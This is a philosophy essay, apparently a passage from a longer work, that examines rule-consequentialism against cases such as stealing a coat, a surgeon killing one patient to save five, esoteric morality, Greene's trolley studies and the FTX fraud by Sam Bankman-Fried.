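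This doesn't bring back the requirement to do the most good. Rosa cannot appeal to the disaster rule, because one thin coat is not a disaster and the difference at stake is a single unit. With rare exceptions, the rule applies only when much more than that is at stake. The exceptions arise because any definite boundary has cases just on either side. If a loss of 1,000 units counted as a disaster and a loss of 999 did not, one unit could occasionally decide whether someone was allowed to steal. Hooker acknowledges that such cases could arise but thinks they would be extremely rare.

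Defining a disaster is a harder problem. According to the Stanford entry, the answer may depend on which rule someone would have to break. Hooker mentions a death or long-lasting misery as bad enough to justify breaking a promise that isn't very important. Presumably it would take more to justify seriously injuring an innocent person. Woodard suggests that the disaster rule marks the cases in which the ordinary reason to prevent harm is stronger than the reasons against lying, stealing or injuring someone, rather than adding a reason that defeats all the others. This seems a better description because it explains why what counts as a disaster varies with the rule, but it still doesn't determine how bad the harm must be in each case.

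Driver gives an example that makes the vagueness look more serious. Molly could save hundreds of children from going blind by giving her entire fortune to Oxfam. If that many children going blind is a disaster, it seems that she must give up everything. Hooker limits the rule by requiring sacrifices only until they add up to a significant loss over a person's whole life. So Molly can keep a good deal of her money, though Driver wonders whether people who thought about it carefully would always agree. The limit is also vague, which Hooker accepts because it keeps the rule flexible enough to cover very different lives.

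A critic could make the opposite objection, that the rule doesn't do enough. Card notes that Hooker's theory still requires people to keep a rule when doing so would have very bad results that fall short of disaster. But anyone who defends a moderate prohibition has to accept this, and it is hard to see how a rule could be firm otherwise. Card also complains that Hooker does not explain precisely how the exception for disasters fits into the rest of his theory. Hooker later answered that a society whose members break other rules to prevent disasters will have fewer disasters, so the exception passes the same test as the rule.

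That answer also helps explain why a threshold falls where it does. A rule-consequentialist can say that the threshold should be as low as it can go before the harm from mistakes, excuses and lost trust outweighs the good of the additional rescues. This would explain why the threshold for borrowing a car is much lower than for killing its owner, since people have far more to fear from neighbours who might kill them by mistake than from neighbours who might take their cars by mistake. But nobody has worked out where either threshold falls, and a precise figure would be useless in a rule that children had to learn and adults had to apply in an emergency.

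### If people were different

The comparison between codes A and B depended on the burden of teaching each one. Suppose a drug allowed children to internalise any code with a burden of only 1. A would still be worth n − 1, but B, which includes exceptions for needy people taking from wealthy ones, would now be worth n + 4. In that society Rosa might do nothing wrong in taking the coat, even though it would belong to Victor as much as before.

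Critics object that at least some moral rules do not seem to depend on what people are like. Hooker and Fletcher, citing Arneson, exclude future generations if genetic engineering or some other technology has changed their nature, so the habits of these altered descendants don't determine what is wrong for us. But the objection is about what would be wrong if we were like them, so the exclusion doesn't answer it.

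Few people mind if property rules depend on circumstances, but it is much harder to believe that killing a healthy person for his organs would become acceptable if children learned faster. A rule-consequentialist can reply that almost any creatures who can die and want to live would need a strict rule against killing. That rule would still depend on circumstances, though far less than property rules do.

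### Whether the justification is still consequentialist

Hooker supports his principle by arguing that it fits our moral convictions, including the conviction that stealing is wrong. I think the consequences of a rule against stealing could still explain why stealing is wrong, and that anyone who suspects only the convictions support the rule is confusing what explains a fact with how we know about it. Falling apples, for example, are evidence for a theory of gravity, and the theory still explains why they fall. In the same way, our conviction that Rosa should leave the coat could be evidence for rule-consequentialism, while the good done by the rule explains why she should.

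So Hooker supports a consequentialist explanation with non-consequentialist evidence. This limits whom he can persuade, because he offers the explanation to people who already believe that stealing is wrong even when it would do slightly more good. He doesn't show that a concern for good consequences would by itself lead anyone to that belief, and his reply to the charge of incoherence depends on his not trying to show this. Rajczi adds, using a distinction much like Kagan's between factors and foundations, that the same code could have a different foundation. Someone could accept it because nobody could reasonably reject it, or because everyone could will it as a universal law. On either view, something other than the good would ultimately explain why stealing is wrong.

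Susan Wolf and David Copp have tried to supply a deeper reason for rule-consequentialism. Wolf treats morality as a practice, much as Rawls treated promising. She argues that a person can agree that the point of the practice is to do the most good without making that the point of her own life. Copp thinks the purpose of morality is to enable people to live together and cooperate with little conflict. Hooker accepts this picture and agrees that it suits rule-consequentialism, but says that it also needs an argument, which would again have to appeal to our moral convictions.

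A recent hybrid of act- and rule-consequentialism is meant to give Rosa a reason of the kind Rajczi found missing. It uses two rankings of outcomes. An impartial observer ranks them by well-being and similar goods, and uses this ranking to select the best code. Rosa's own ranking includes all of those goods, but also values her acting from a virtue, such as honesty, by following a rule in that code. A trait is a virtue only if it would do good where other people shared it and is also desirable in the world as it is. The right act is the one highest in Rosa's own ranking.

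Suppose acting honestly is worth 5 units in her ranking. Taking the coat does 1 unit more good than leaving it, so leaving it is better by 4, and she should leave it. If stealing something would do 6 units more good, she should steal it. The theory therefore has a threshold without a separate rule about disasters. It can also handle some strange cases that are problems for simple versions of rule-consequentialism. In one, a gremlin will make everyone very happy if they all accept a rule to do a jumping jack at noon, but will give everyone a headache if anyone does one when the others have not accepted the rule. A willingness to do jumping jacks alone is not desirable in the actual world, so it is not a virtue, and the theory does not require anyone to do one.

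The hybrid's weakness is that the figure of 5 isn't derived from the good that the rule does. If honesty were worth almost nothing, the theory would give the same verdicts as act-consequentialism, and if it were worth an enormous amount, Rosa would hardly ever be allowed to steal. The hybrid's defenders would set the weight by consulting moral convictions about cases, as Hooker does when deciding how much priority to give the worst off. But the weight decides whether Rosa may take the coat, so choosing it to match the conviction that she may not would assume the answer. Hooker's version at least derives that answer from what would happen if people learned a different rule.

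## Killing one patient to save five

Suppose a hospital has one large dose of a scarce drug, enough to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Most people think the doctors should save the five. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) asked why, if so, the doctors may not kill a man to get spare parts for patients who need grafts, or to make a serum from his body that would save several lives. As with the drug, one person would die and more people would live.

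The best-known version of the spare-parts case comes from *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985). A surgeon whose transplants always succeed has five patients who will die today without new organs. A healthy young man whose organs could save all five comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he refuses. Everyone Thomson consulted said that the surgeon must not operate without his consent. They also all said that the driver of a runaway trolley may turn it away from five workmen onto a side track, where it will kill one. So the people who object to the operation do think that the number of deaths can matter.

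Ross's promiser could do one more unit of good by breaking his word. The surgeon has a far better reason to break a rule, since killing one patient would leave four more people alive than refusing would. Yet people are even surer that the rule against killing holds.

### What the surgeon has to worry about

In any real hospital, an act-consequentialist surgeon would have good reasons not to kill the young man. One is that transplants sometimes fail, though this reason is weaker than it looks. If each transplant succeeds with probability p, the five operations save 5p lives on average at the loss of one, which is a net gain whenever p is above one in five.

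The risk of discovery matters much more. Nurses and an anaesthetist would be in the room, and the young man's family would want to know what happened at his check-up. If the news got out, people would avoid hospitals, and some would die of illnesses that doctors could have cured. As an invented example, suppose each transplant has an 80 per cent chance of success, so that operating saves three lives on average after counting the young man's death, and suppose exposure would eventually lead to 1,000 deaths. The surgeon should then refuse unless the chance of exposure is below 3 in 1,000. A surgeon who kills once may also find it easier to kill again, and a second killing would make the secret harder to keep.

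The surgeon may also have a better option than killing the young man. In a Harvard University course handout's version of the case, all five patients have the same rare blood type, so the surgeon can wait for the heart patient to die and give his two lungs and two kidneys to the other four. Those four and the young man then survive, and killing the young man would also leave five survivors.

As with McCloskey's sheriff, a critic can change the story to exclude each of these reasons. The heart patient will outlive the other four by an hour, so his organs will come too late to save them. The transplants cannot fail, and the surgeon will never do it again. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, published in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), the utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer describe a version that also removes the risk of discovery. A surgeon is about to perform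 a delicate brain operation that should let her patient lead a fairly normal life. Four other patients need his heart, liver and kidneys. If he dies on the table, nobody will have any reason to suspect her. She knows nothing about the five patients that would make one life count for more than another.

The only remaining difference is that four people die if she does her job properly and one dies if she doesn't, so act-consequentialism implies that she should kill her patient. Few people find the killing more acceptable because it is undetectable, and many would probably think the secrecy makes it worse.

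### Right as long as nobody finds out

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the surgeon would be right to kill the one patient. They are defending a view of the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held in *The Methods of Ethics* that complete secrecy can make it right to do something that it would be wrong to recommend to anyone, even in private. Sidgwick called this esoteric morality, and he thought utilitarians should keep the doctrine itself fairly quiet. He added that a utilitarian may reasonably want people in general to reject some utilitarian conclusions.

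De Lazari-Radek and Singer give a milder example. A general learns that a soldier with two small children has deserted, which is punishable by life imprisonment. Only one or two people the general trusts know about it. He sends the soldier to work behind the lines and orders his officers to destroy the records. If the whole army knew that fathers could desert without punishment, it would fight less well. Since the army won't find out, the general can spare the children the loss of their father without weakening it.

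The surgeon's case is more extreme because exposure would do much more harm. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think an absolute rule against killing patients is clearly justified. Such killings would hardly ever do good, patients who knew about them could not trust their doctors, and telling doctors they may kill would encourage arrogance in a profession already inclined to it. And no real surgeon can be certain of secrecy. The two philosophers would therefore tell surgeons, in private and in public, never to consider killing a patient who wants to live. But they hold that a surgeon who somehow had perfect foresight would act rightly if she ignored this advice.

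In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (2020), Cholbi defines an esoteric theory as one whose truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it in their decisions. By this definition, act-consequentialism is very likely esoteric for surgeons. Hooker thinks this disqualifies it. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), he defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for everyone to know, teach, and use to justify themselves to one another. Rawls had accepted the same requirement and traced it to Kant.

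De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that philosophers who build publicity into the definition of morality are avoiding a real question about whether an act can be right only if it stays secret. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, agrees that the usual arguments for requiring publicity fail. A definition cannot settle what the surgeon should do, because she could agree to use the word "morality" only for rules fit for public use and still wonder whether to save the four.

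Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, gives a better argument, based on blame. He quotes de Lazari-Radek and Singer's claims in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) that the public should sometimes react with hostility when a justified secret breach of a rule comes to light, because otherwise people will think the rule has lapsed, and that blaming someone for following the best decision procedure would rarely do any good. On these claims, people should condemn the surgeon for acting rightly if she kills her patient and somebody finds out, but nobody should blame her if she wrongly refuses and four people die. Hooker avoids this split between blame and wrongness, as he did over Rosa's coat, by using the same rules to decide both.

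The book had tried to preserve one connection between wrongness and blame by saying that a person's conscience should reproach her when she has done wrong. Hooker imagined a paralysed man on his deathbed who realises how badly he has failed to maximise utility. Reproaching himself would only make his last days more miserable, so utilitarianism implies that he should not do it. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek, 2016) concedes the point. A surgeon who refuses to kill therefore need not even feel guilty, unless her guilt would be useful.

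"Wrong" now means only that the surgeon had decisive reason to do something else. Hooker objects that people can go against decisive reasons without doing anything morally wrong, for example by choosing the flavour of sorbet they like less. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that this choice is wrong because it brings less pleasure into the world, though it is not very wrong. They admit that many people will find this answer absurd. This use of "wrong" also changes the dispute about the surgeon. They could agree with Hooker that killing the patient is wrong in the sense connected with blame, and disagree only about whether she should do it.

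De Lazari-Radek and Singer also tried to show that Hooker's own theory needs secrets. They imagined a country of a million people who can follow only very simple rules, and one genius. Its soldiers must learn to stay at their posts until someone orders a retreat, because otherwise they would run at the first excuse. The genius correctly sees that his platoon's position is hopeless, and he escapes. If he tells a television crew that he was following a rule about preventing disasters, other soldiers will start to make the same excuse, which would itself be a disaster. So the rule about preventing disasters seems to require him to lie. Hooker replies only that rule-utilitarians have been thinking about people of broadly similar intelligence. That restriction is fair for most purposes, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer can say that it also leaves out the surgeon with perfect foresight.

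Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism" because it seemed to suit colonial administrators who ruled by principles they kept from their subjects. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that deceiving people for their own good is not always wrong. They cite a Catholic handbook of medical ethics that lets a nurse tell an anxious, feverish patient that his temperature is normal today, if she silently adds "for someone in your condition". But the nurse deceives her patient for his own benefit, whereas the surgeon exploits her patient's trust to kill him for the benefit of others. Williams's complaint is therefore more serious against the surgeon than against the general or the nurse.

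Philosophers who publicly defend secrecy also become harder to trust. *Singer and the Noble Lie*, a critical blog post, suggests that when Singer publicly asks people to give about 10 per cent of their income, he is hiding a much more demanding view because a moderate request raises more money. The post offers no direct evidence, but the suspicion is hard to dismiss because Singer has defended concealment. Patients would find it just as hard to dismiss their suspicions of a surgeon who agreed with the article defending secrecy.

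Esoteric morality is consistent, and it is hard to avoid if one accepts act-consequentialism. It justifies teaching people that surgeons must never kill their patients, but it also implies that this rule is false.

### Whether to trust the horror

Another response is that people who condemn the secret killing have not fully taken in the story. The same doubt arose about the framing of innocent people. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who trained as a philosopher, used experiments to develop this response.

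Greene's experiments often used another of Thomson's cases. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and someone on a footbridge can stop it only by pushing a very large man onto the track. Everyone Thomson asked thought this would be wrong. In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of two groups of nine people as they considered sixty dilemmas. "Personal" dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than "impersonal" ones like diverting the trolley with a switch. People who approved of personal harms also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. Greene concluded that quick emotional responses produce most deontological judgements, and that slower reasoning produces most consequentialist ones.

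In a 2009 study, Greene and another group of colleagues tried to find out what sets off the emotional response. They gave different people different versions of the footbridge story and asked whether the killing was morally acceptable. When the agent pushed the man with his hands, 31 per cent approved, and when he used a pole, 33 per cent did. When he dropped the man through a trapdoor by pressing a switch, 59 per cent approved if the two were close together and 63 per cent if they were some distance apart. Approval depended on whether the agent's own muscles supplied the force that moved the victim, which Greene calls personal force. Touching the victim and being close to him made little difference.

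Greene argues that this factor has no moral importance. If a friend telephoned from the footbridge to ask what to do, it would be strange to reply that the answer depends on whether he has a switch. Greene compares the reaction to an alarm that responds to ordinary violence. The alarm is useful because such violence almost never does any good in everyday life, but it goes off even when five lives depend on the shove. If the same alarm produces our horror at the surgeon, that horror is weak evidence about whether a killing that really would save more lives is wrong.

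Later studies found similar patterns around the world. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported answers that 70,000 people in 42 countries had given on a website. Overall, 81 per cent approved of turning the trolley with a switch and 51 per cent approved of pushing the man, and in every country more people approved of the switch. In 2022 Bence Bago and colleagues repeated the 2009 experiments in 45 countries and found that personal force affected people's judgments in Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. Greene's finding therefore extends beyond American students. But a pattern found worldwide could reflect either a shared moral insight or a shared bias. Thomson's "everybody" was also too strong, since about half of Awad's participants approved of the push.

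*Debate with Truth-Teller Part 1*, an online polemic against deontology, cites further evidence. In a 2007 study by Koenigs and colleagues, people with damage to a part of the brain that helps generate emotions gave more utilitarian answers, and other researchers have linked careful reflection to utilitarian judgements. It takes the first finding as proof that emotion is responsible for judgements against utilitarianism, but the finding suggests at most that emotion contributes to them. Fear also contributes to the judgement that a cliff edge is dangerous, and losing that fear to a brain injury would not make someone a better judge of the danger.

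Selim Berker criticised Greene's evidence about response times in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). He pointed out that the personal dilemmas included cases, such as killing a disagreeable boss, that almost everyone condemns at once. These quick answers lowered the average time for disapproval, so they could have made approval look slower even if no one had to overcome an emotion to approve. The difference disappeared when another team reanalysed the data without such cases.

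Berker's main objection would apply even if the data were perfect. To conclude that we should distrust the footbridge reaction, Greene needs the premise that personal force is morally irrelevant, and no brain scan can establish that. He has to rely on our intuition that using a switch instead of pushing someone makes no moral difference. We may learn from the experiments which features our judgements respond to, and be surprised, but we still rely on ordinary moral intuition to judge which of those features matter.

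This seems right, and it leaves Greene with a respectable argument about the footbridge. If people approve of dropping a man through a trapdoor but not of pushing him, one of the judgements is probably mistaken. The argument is much less effective against the transplant case. Foot describes a hospital that can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a patient who can't be moved. The doctors would need only enough force to turn on a machine, yet Thomson still thinks they plainly may not do it. A surgeon who killed her patient by raising the dose on a drip would not seem much better than one who used a scalpel.

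If Greene were also right about the surgeon, there would be no deontological claim about the secret killing left to justify. Consequentialists could trust people's horror at the killing in real hospitals, where consequentialists also think it would be wrong, and ignore that horror in stories that assume perfect foresight.

### What the patient could complain of

Suppose the surgeon works in a real hospital, and an act-consequentialist correctly works out that killing the young man would do more harm than good. The conclusion that she must not kill him is right, but the explanation may still be wrong. If she said she must not kill him because people would lose confidence in the hospital, she would seem to have missed the point, since the young man's objection would be that she had no right to kill him.

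The crudest form of this objection, that consequentialists care only about the hospital, is unfair. The young man would lose perhaps fifty years of life, and any competent calculation includes that loss. If the surgeon killed him out of curiosity, the main consequentialist reason against it would be the harm to him, and the damage to public confidence would come second.

The answer works less well when the killing would save five people. Suppose the loss of trust would lead to 10 deaths. Operating saves 5 people, kills 1 and leads to another 10 deaths, for a total of −6, so the surgeon should refuse. Suppose instead that the young man has an undetected condition that will kill him painlessly within the hour without damaging his organs. He then loses almost nothing by being killed, and the total is about −5, so the surgeon should still refuse. If he is healthy but nobody's trust is at stake,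 the total is +4 and she should operate. Although his life counts in the calculation, the verdict depends on the loss of trust, so he would be right to complain that he is protected by other people's fear of hospitals.

The loss of the patient's life also doesn't distinguish killing from letting die. The patient who needed the whole dose of Foot's drug loses his life too, and he may have been just as young. The doctors could have saved him, but hardly anyone thinks they were wrong to save the five instead. If the loss of a life explained why the surgeon may not kill one person to save five, it would also be wrong for the doctors to let one die to save five. Foot explains the difference by saying that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. She remarks that a man may not commit murder even to bring food to his starving children.

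A consequentialist might try to reproduce Foot's distinction by counting a killing as worse than a natural death. If one killing is as bad as 1 + k natural deaths, then killing one patient to save five does more harm than good whenever k is greater than 4. But nothing about the young man's loss justifies such a large k, so this approach has the same fault as adding a penalty for broken promises.

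The theory would also sometimes give the wrong answer. Thomson imagines that the five patients are dying because the surgeon poisoned them, hoping to inherit their money. He now repents. If he doesn't operate, all five will die and he will have killed them, which on this theory is as bad as 5(1 + k). If he operates, he kills only the young man, which is as bad as 1 + k. The higher k is, the stronger the theory's case for operating, but Thomson thinks that he plainly must not, because having poisoned the five gives him no more right to the young man's organs.

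The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another attempt, which it associates with Bentham and Anthony Quinton. On this view, people have a duty not to make the world worse by acts with bad consequences, but no duty to make it better. The surgeon therefore has a duty not to kill the young man, and no opposing duty to save the five. This separates killing from letting die, but it also implies that nobody has a duty to pull a drowning child from a pond. It also requires counting the young man's death as a bad consequence while ignoring the five lives saved by the same operation. According to the entry, it is doubtful that a consistent consequentialist could have a reason for doing so.

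Non-consequentialists also have difficulty explaining why the surgeon may not kill the young man. They can say that killing him would wrong him, but Thomson thinks that an act can wrong someone and still be permissible. She considers a bystander who sees the runaway trolley and turns it onto the side track. She thinks the bystander may do this, although he would only be letting the five die if he did nothing. She also thinks he wrongs the workman on the side track, because the workman never volunteered his life for the others. Turning the trolley is permissible, but it is "a wrong to him all the same". If she is right, the fact that an act wrongs someone does not by itself make it impermissible. A consequentialist could even say that the surgeon who kills in secret wrongs her patient but acts rightly, which would acknowledge the patient's complaint without protecting him.

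Thomson's own explanation is that the bystander makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and that turning a trolley does not in itself violate anyone's rights. The surgeon creates a new threat, since lung failure was never going to spread to the young man. Thomson admits that it isn't clear to her why people may redirect a threat but not create one. Deontologists who ground the prohibition in the surgeon's duty to keep her own hands clean have a different problem, because their explanation seems to be more about the surgeon than about the young man. It is therefore unfair to reject a consequentialist explanation merely because it is incomplete. But Thomson's account, unlike the act-consequentialist's, begins with the young man's right, which is also where his own complaint begins.

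Rule-consequentialists can better explain why the surgeon must not kill the young man. Everyone can obey a rule against killing at the same time, usually with little sacrifice, whereas a rule that required people to save every life they could would leave them little time for anything else. People also have special reason to fear a surgeon who might decide to kill them. The best rules would therefore forbid killing much more strictly than letting die, and they would make the young man's refusal decisive. On this view, the surgeon must not kill him because he has not agreed to die, and the general good explains why his consent matters so much. He is one of the people whose security the rule protects, and Mill could add that, if the surgeon kills him, he is the one society ought to have defended.

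John Harris's proposal in *The Survival Lottery* (1975) is a good test of this explanation. He imagined a society that gives everyone a number and, whenever two or more people need organs, draws the number of a healthy person to supply them. Suppose five in every 1,000 people would die each year for lack of organs, and the lottery could save them by killing one. Each person's risk would fall from five in 1,000 to one in 1,000. The scheme is public, so nobody has to keep a secret, and no surgeon chooses the victim.

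A rule-consequentialist can still object to the lottery because people might hide from the authorities or take less care of their own organs, and it would be hard to bring up children to accept being killed if they were chosen. These reasons are probably enough to reject it in any society we know. But if people could learn to live with the lottery as calmly as they live with the risk of a car accident, a rule allowing it might be the best one, and a young man who was chosen would then have no right to refuse. Most people would think he still had that right. Rule-consequentialism can explain why the surgeon must not kill him in a society like ours, but it makes his right to refuse depend on how well other people would adjust to the lottery.

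## Fraud for a good cause

Many people get the chance to take money secretly, and some believe they would put it to better use than its owners. Unlike the surgeon who kills in secret, they don't have perfect foresight. Critics of consequentialism now most often mention FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was earning money to give it away.

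As a student, Bankman-Fried met the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. The movement tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. One of its suggestions was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. Bankman-Fried became a trader and later said he gave away about half of what he earned, according to YesPress' *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026). He co-founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019.

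FTX told customers that their deposits were safe, while Bankman-Fried let Alameda use them. The appeal court later wrote that he treated FTX as his "own personal piggy bank" and spent customers' money on property, political donations and investments, according to Investment Executive's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction*. When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022, Alameda's net assets shrank from $40 billion to $10 billion, according to ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. Bankman-Fried had stolen $8 billion, according to Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026).

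A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. The following March, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. An appeals court upheld the conviction, sentence and forfeiture on 12 June 2026. Bankman-Fried still says he is innocent and describes the collapse as a run on the bank. He has applied for a presidential pardon, and on 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to review the case. As of late October, the government's response was due on 16 November and the court had set no date to decide whether to hear the case, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

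Many customers have since got their money back. By July 2026, customers with approved claims were due to have received 105 per cent of what FTX owed them, so if Lena had $10,000 in her account when FTX failed, she would have $10,500. Customers who held cryptocurrency did much worse, because the bankruptcy court valued it at the low prices of November 2022. One bitcoin became a claim for about $17,000, but by the end of 2024 a bitcoin was worth more than $90,000. The repayments also depended a good deal on luck. White mentions in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic became very valuable after the collapse.

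Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and would eventually have repaid everyone. The court answered that he had defrauded the customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (quoted in ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). The law therefore treats fraud much as Ross treated promises. Even with the extra $500, Lena can still complain that FTX deceived her about what it was doing with her money.

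A consequentialist need not approve of the fraud just because Lena came out ahead. If he judges acts by the consequences the agent could expect, he will look at the risk Bankman-Fried took with her savings, and a later rise in the value of an investment doesn't make that risk smaller. But he has to explain what would have been wrong with the fraud if the risk had been small and the cause very good.

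### What Bankman-Fried and other effective altruists said

Bankman-Fried denies committing fraud, so he has never defended it as a means to a good end. The most direct evidence about his views comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend. She pleaded guilty and testified against him in 2023. She told the jury that he called himself a utilitarian and thought attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism did not work. She said the only moral rule he thought important was to do whatever would produce the most utility. She added that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal.

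His own remarks are harder to interpret. In the summer of 2022 he told Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, that it was a bad idea to do unethical things to get money to give away. When she reminded him of this a few days after FTX went bankrupt, he wrote that it was "not true, not really". He also agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. These replies could mean that he had secretly thought good ends justified dishonest means, or that he had never cared much about ethics. He later said he had thought he was chatting privately with a friend.

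Leading effective altruists condemned the fraud. MacAskill wrote that week that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had abandoned the movement's principles. He added that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose reasoning that the ends justify the means. Two months before the collapse, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of one of the movement's largest funders, had already warned that trying to maximise any single thing is dangerous. He argued that effective altruism had avoided disaster largely because its members did not take maximising too literally.

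None of this shows that utilitarian reasoning caused the fraud. Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence, and many people steal from customers without any moral theory. Kaplan said at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried knew he was doing wrong and regretted only "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught" (No BS Bitcoin, *Sam Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison for Fraud*). MacAskill later doubted that Bankman-Fried had made any careful calculation, citing Eugene Soltes, a Harvard business professor who interviewed dozens of white-collar criminals and found that few had weighed the costs and benefits of their crimes.

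Ellison's testimony still raises the question of whether a consistent utilitarian can justify a firm rule against stealing. If she remembered correctly, Bankman-Fried thought this was impossible, a view that Hare spent much of his career arguing against.

### Hare's archangel and the rest of us

Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) describes two imaginary characters, the archangel and the prole. The archangel knows everything relevant, thinks with superhuman speed and has no bias towards himself or his friends. He can work out which act would be best in any situation, so he does not need rules. The prole has the ordinary human weaknesses to an extreme degree. He cannot reason about moral principles and has to rely on the ones he learned from other people.

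Hare thought that everyone resembles both characters, to different degrees and at different times. He therefore divided moral thinking into two levels. At the critical level, people with time to reflect think as much like the archangel as they can, and choose the general principles that would do the most good if people accepted them. At the intuitive level, they act on these principles without reconsidering them each time, and are reluctant to break them and feel guilty if they do. People return to the critical level when two principles conflict, or when a case is so unusual that the principles were plainly not designed for it.

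Unlike Hooker, who thought that these principles determine which acts are wrong, Hare thought that the right act is still the one the archangel would choose. He thought the principles were the best way for anyone else to find it.

Hare would have good reason to want the owner of an exchange to be deeply averse to using customers' deposits. The owner decides alone, or with a few people who depend on him. He will benefit personally, and if he is already short of money he will be frightened and in a hurry. He can tell himself that he is only borrowing. He is also likely to overlook harms to people outside the company, including the people he means to help. After FTX collapsed, charities lost grants they had counted on, and Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruist organisations, agreed to hand over about $27 million it had received from FTX.

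An act-consequentialist could accept all this and still ask why the owner should follow the rule in the rare cases where he has allowed for these dangers and judges that fraud would be best. We can answer this with a simple calculation.

### How often a judgement in favour of fraud would be correct

Imagine 1,000 occasions on which someone could commit a fraud for a good cause. Suppose fraud would be best on 10 of them, and the person judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, both when fraud would be best and when it would not. He will correctly favour fraud on 9 of those 10 occasions, but he will also wrongly favour it on 99 of the other 990. So of the 108 times he favours fraud, he will be right 9 times, or about 8 per cent.

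Suppose that a justified fraud does 10 units of good and an unjustified one does 20 units of harm. If he acts on all 108 judgements, he does 90 units of good and 1,980 of harm, an average of −17.5 units per fraud. He would do much better to always follow the rule against fraud, which would do no good or harm, even though he is right nine times out of ten overall.

The rule loses this advantage if fraud really would be best often enough. The table varies only that frequency and keeps his accuracy and the size of the gain and loss the same.

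| How often fraud would be best | Chance that a judgement in favour of it is correct | Average result of acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | −17.5 |
| 10% | 50% | −5 |
| 18% | 66% | about 0 |
| 50% | 90% | +7 |

If fraud were best half the time, someone with this person's judgement should trust that judgement. The case for a firm rule therefore depends on justified frauds being rare among the tempting ones. Nobody has measured how rare they are, but the assumption seems safe for a business that holds other people's savings. It would be much less safe for some other kinds of deception. People who hid Jews from the Nazis forged papers and lied to the police, and when they judged that lying would do more good than telling the truth, they were nearly always right. The same reasoning supports a strict rule for the exchange owner and an exception for the rescuers, and most deontologists would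 agree with both results.

However, the owner can choose which group of cases to compare himself with. He might say that his case is nothing like ordinary embezzlement, because he will spend the money on preventing pandemics. Perhaps only 1 in 100 embezzlers does more good than harm, but 1 in 2 does among those with a cause as good as his. Embezzlers with bad motives can tell themselves much the same thing, so he should be suspicious when he finds himself in such a select group. But he can't determine from the calculation which group is the right one.

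He could also try to improve his accuracy. At the original rate of 1 in 100, he would need to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time to break even. No single person is that reliable, but several together might be. If a second person with the same accuracy independently agrees that fraud would be best, the chance that they are correct rises from 8 per cent to 45 per cent, and the average result from −17.5 to −6.5. If a third independently agrees, the chance is 88 per cent and the average result is about +6.4. The agreement of two careful advisers would therefore justify the fraud, if their mistakes and the owner's were independent. But fraud depends on secrecy, so the owner can consult only people he trusts not to report him. They are likely to share his interests and his mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that he is right. This seems to me a better reason for a rule against fraud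 than one person's error rate, because it applies to fraud in particular and not, for example, to openly breaking a law one thinks unjust, which one can discuss with anyone beforehand.

A bigger problem for the argument is that the gain might be far more than 10 units. If a justified fraud did 220 units of good, 11 times the harm of an unjustified one, acting on a judgement in favour of fraud would break even at the original error rates. Someone who thinks his donations could prevent human extinction will easily arrive at a larger figure.

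Bankman-Fried was unusually willing to follow this sort of reasoning. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the one we have. Bankman-Fried was prepared to keep playing, double or nothing. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, so after ten rounds it is about 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840.

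The usual reply is that the owner's unreliable judgement also produced his estimate of the gain. People who choose the option that looks best tend to choose one whose value they have overestimated, and huge estimates about the distant future are especially hard to check. This is a good reason to reduce the estimate, perhaps drastically, but it doesn't guarantee that the reduced figure will be below 220. A consequentialist who accepts very large gains at face value can therefore justify fraud even when he knows that his judgement is usually wrong, and Hare's view has no separate principle that stops him.

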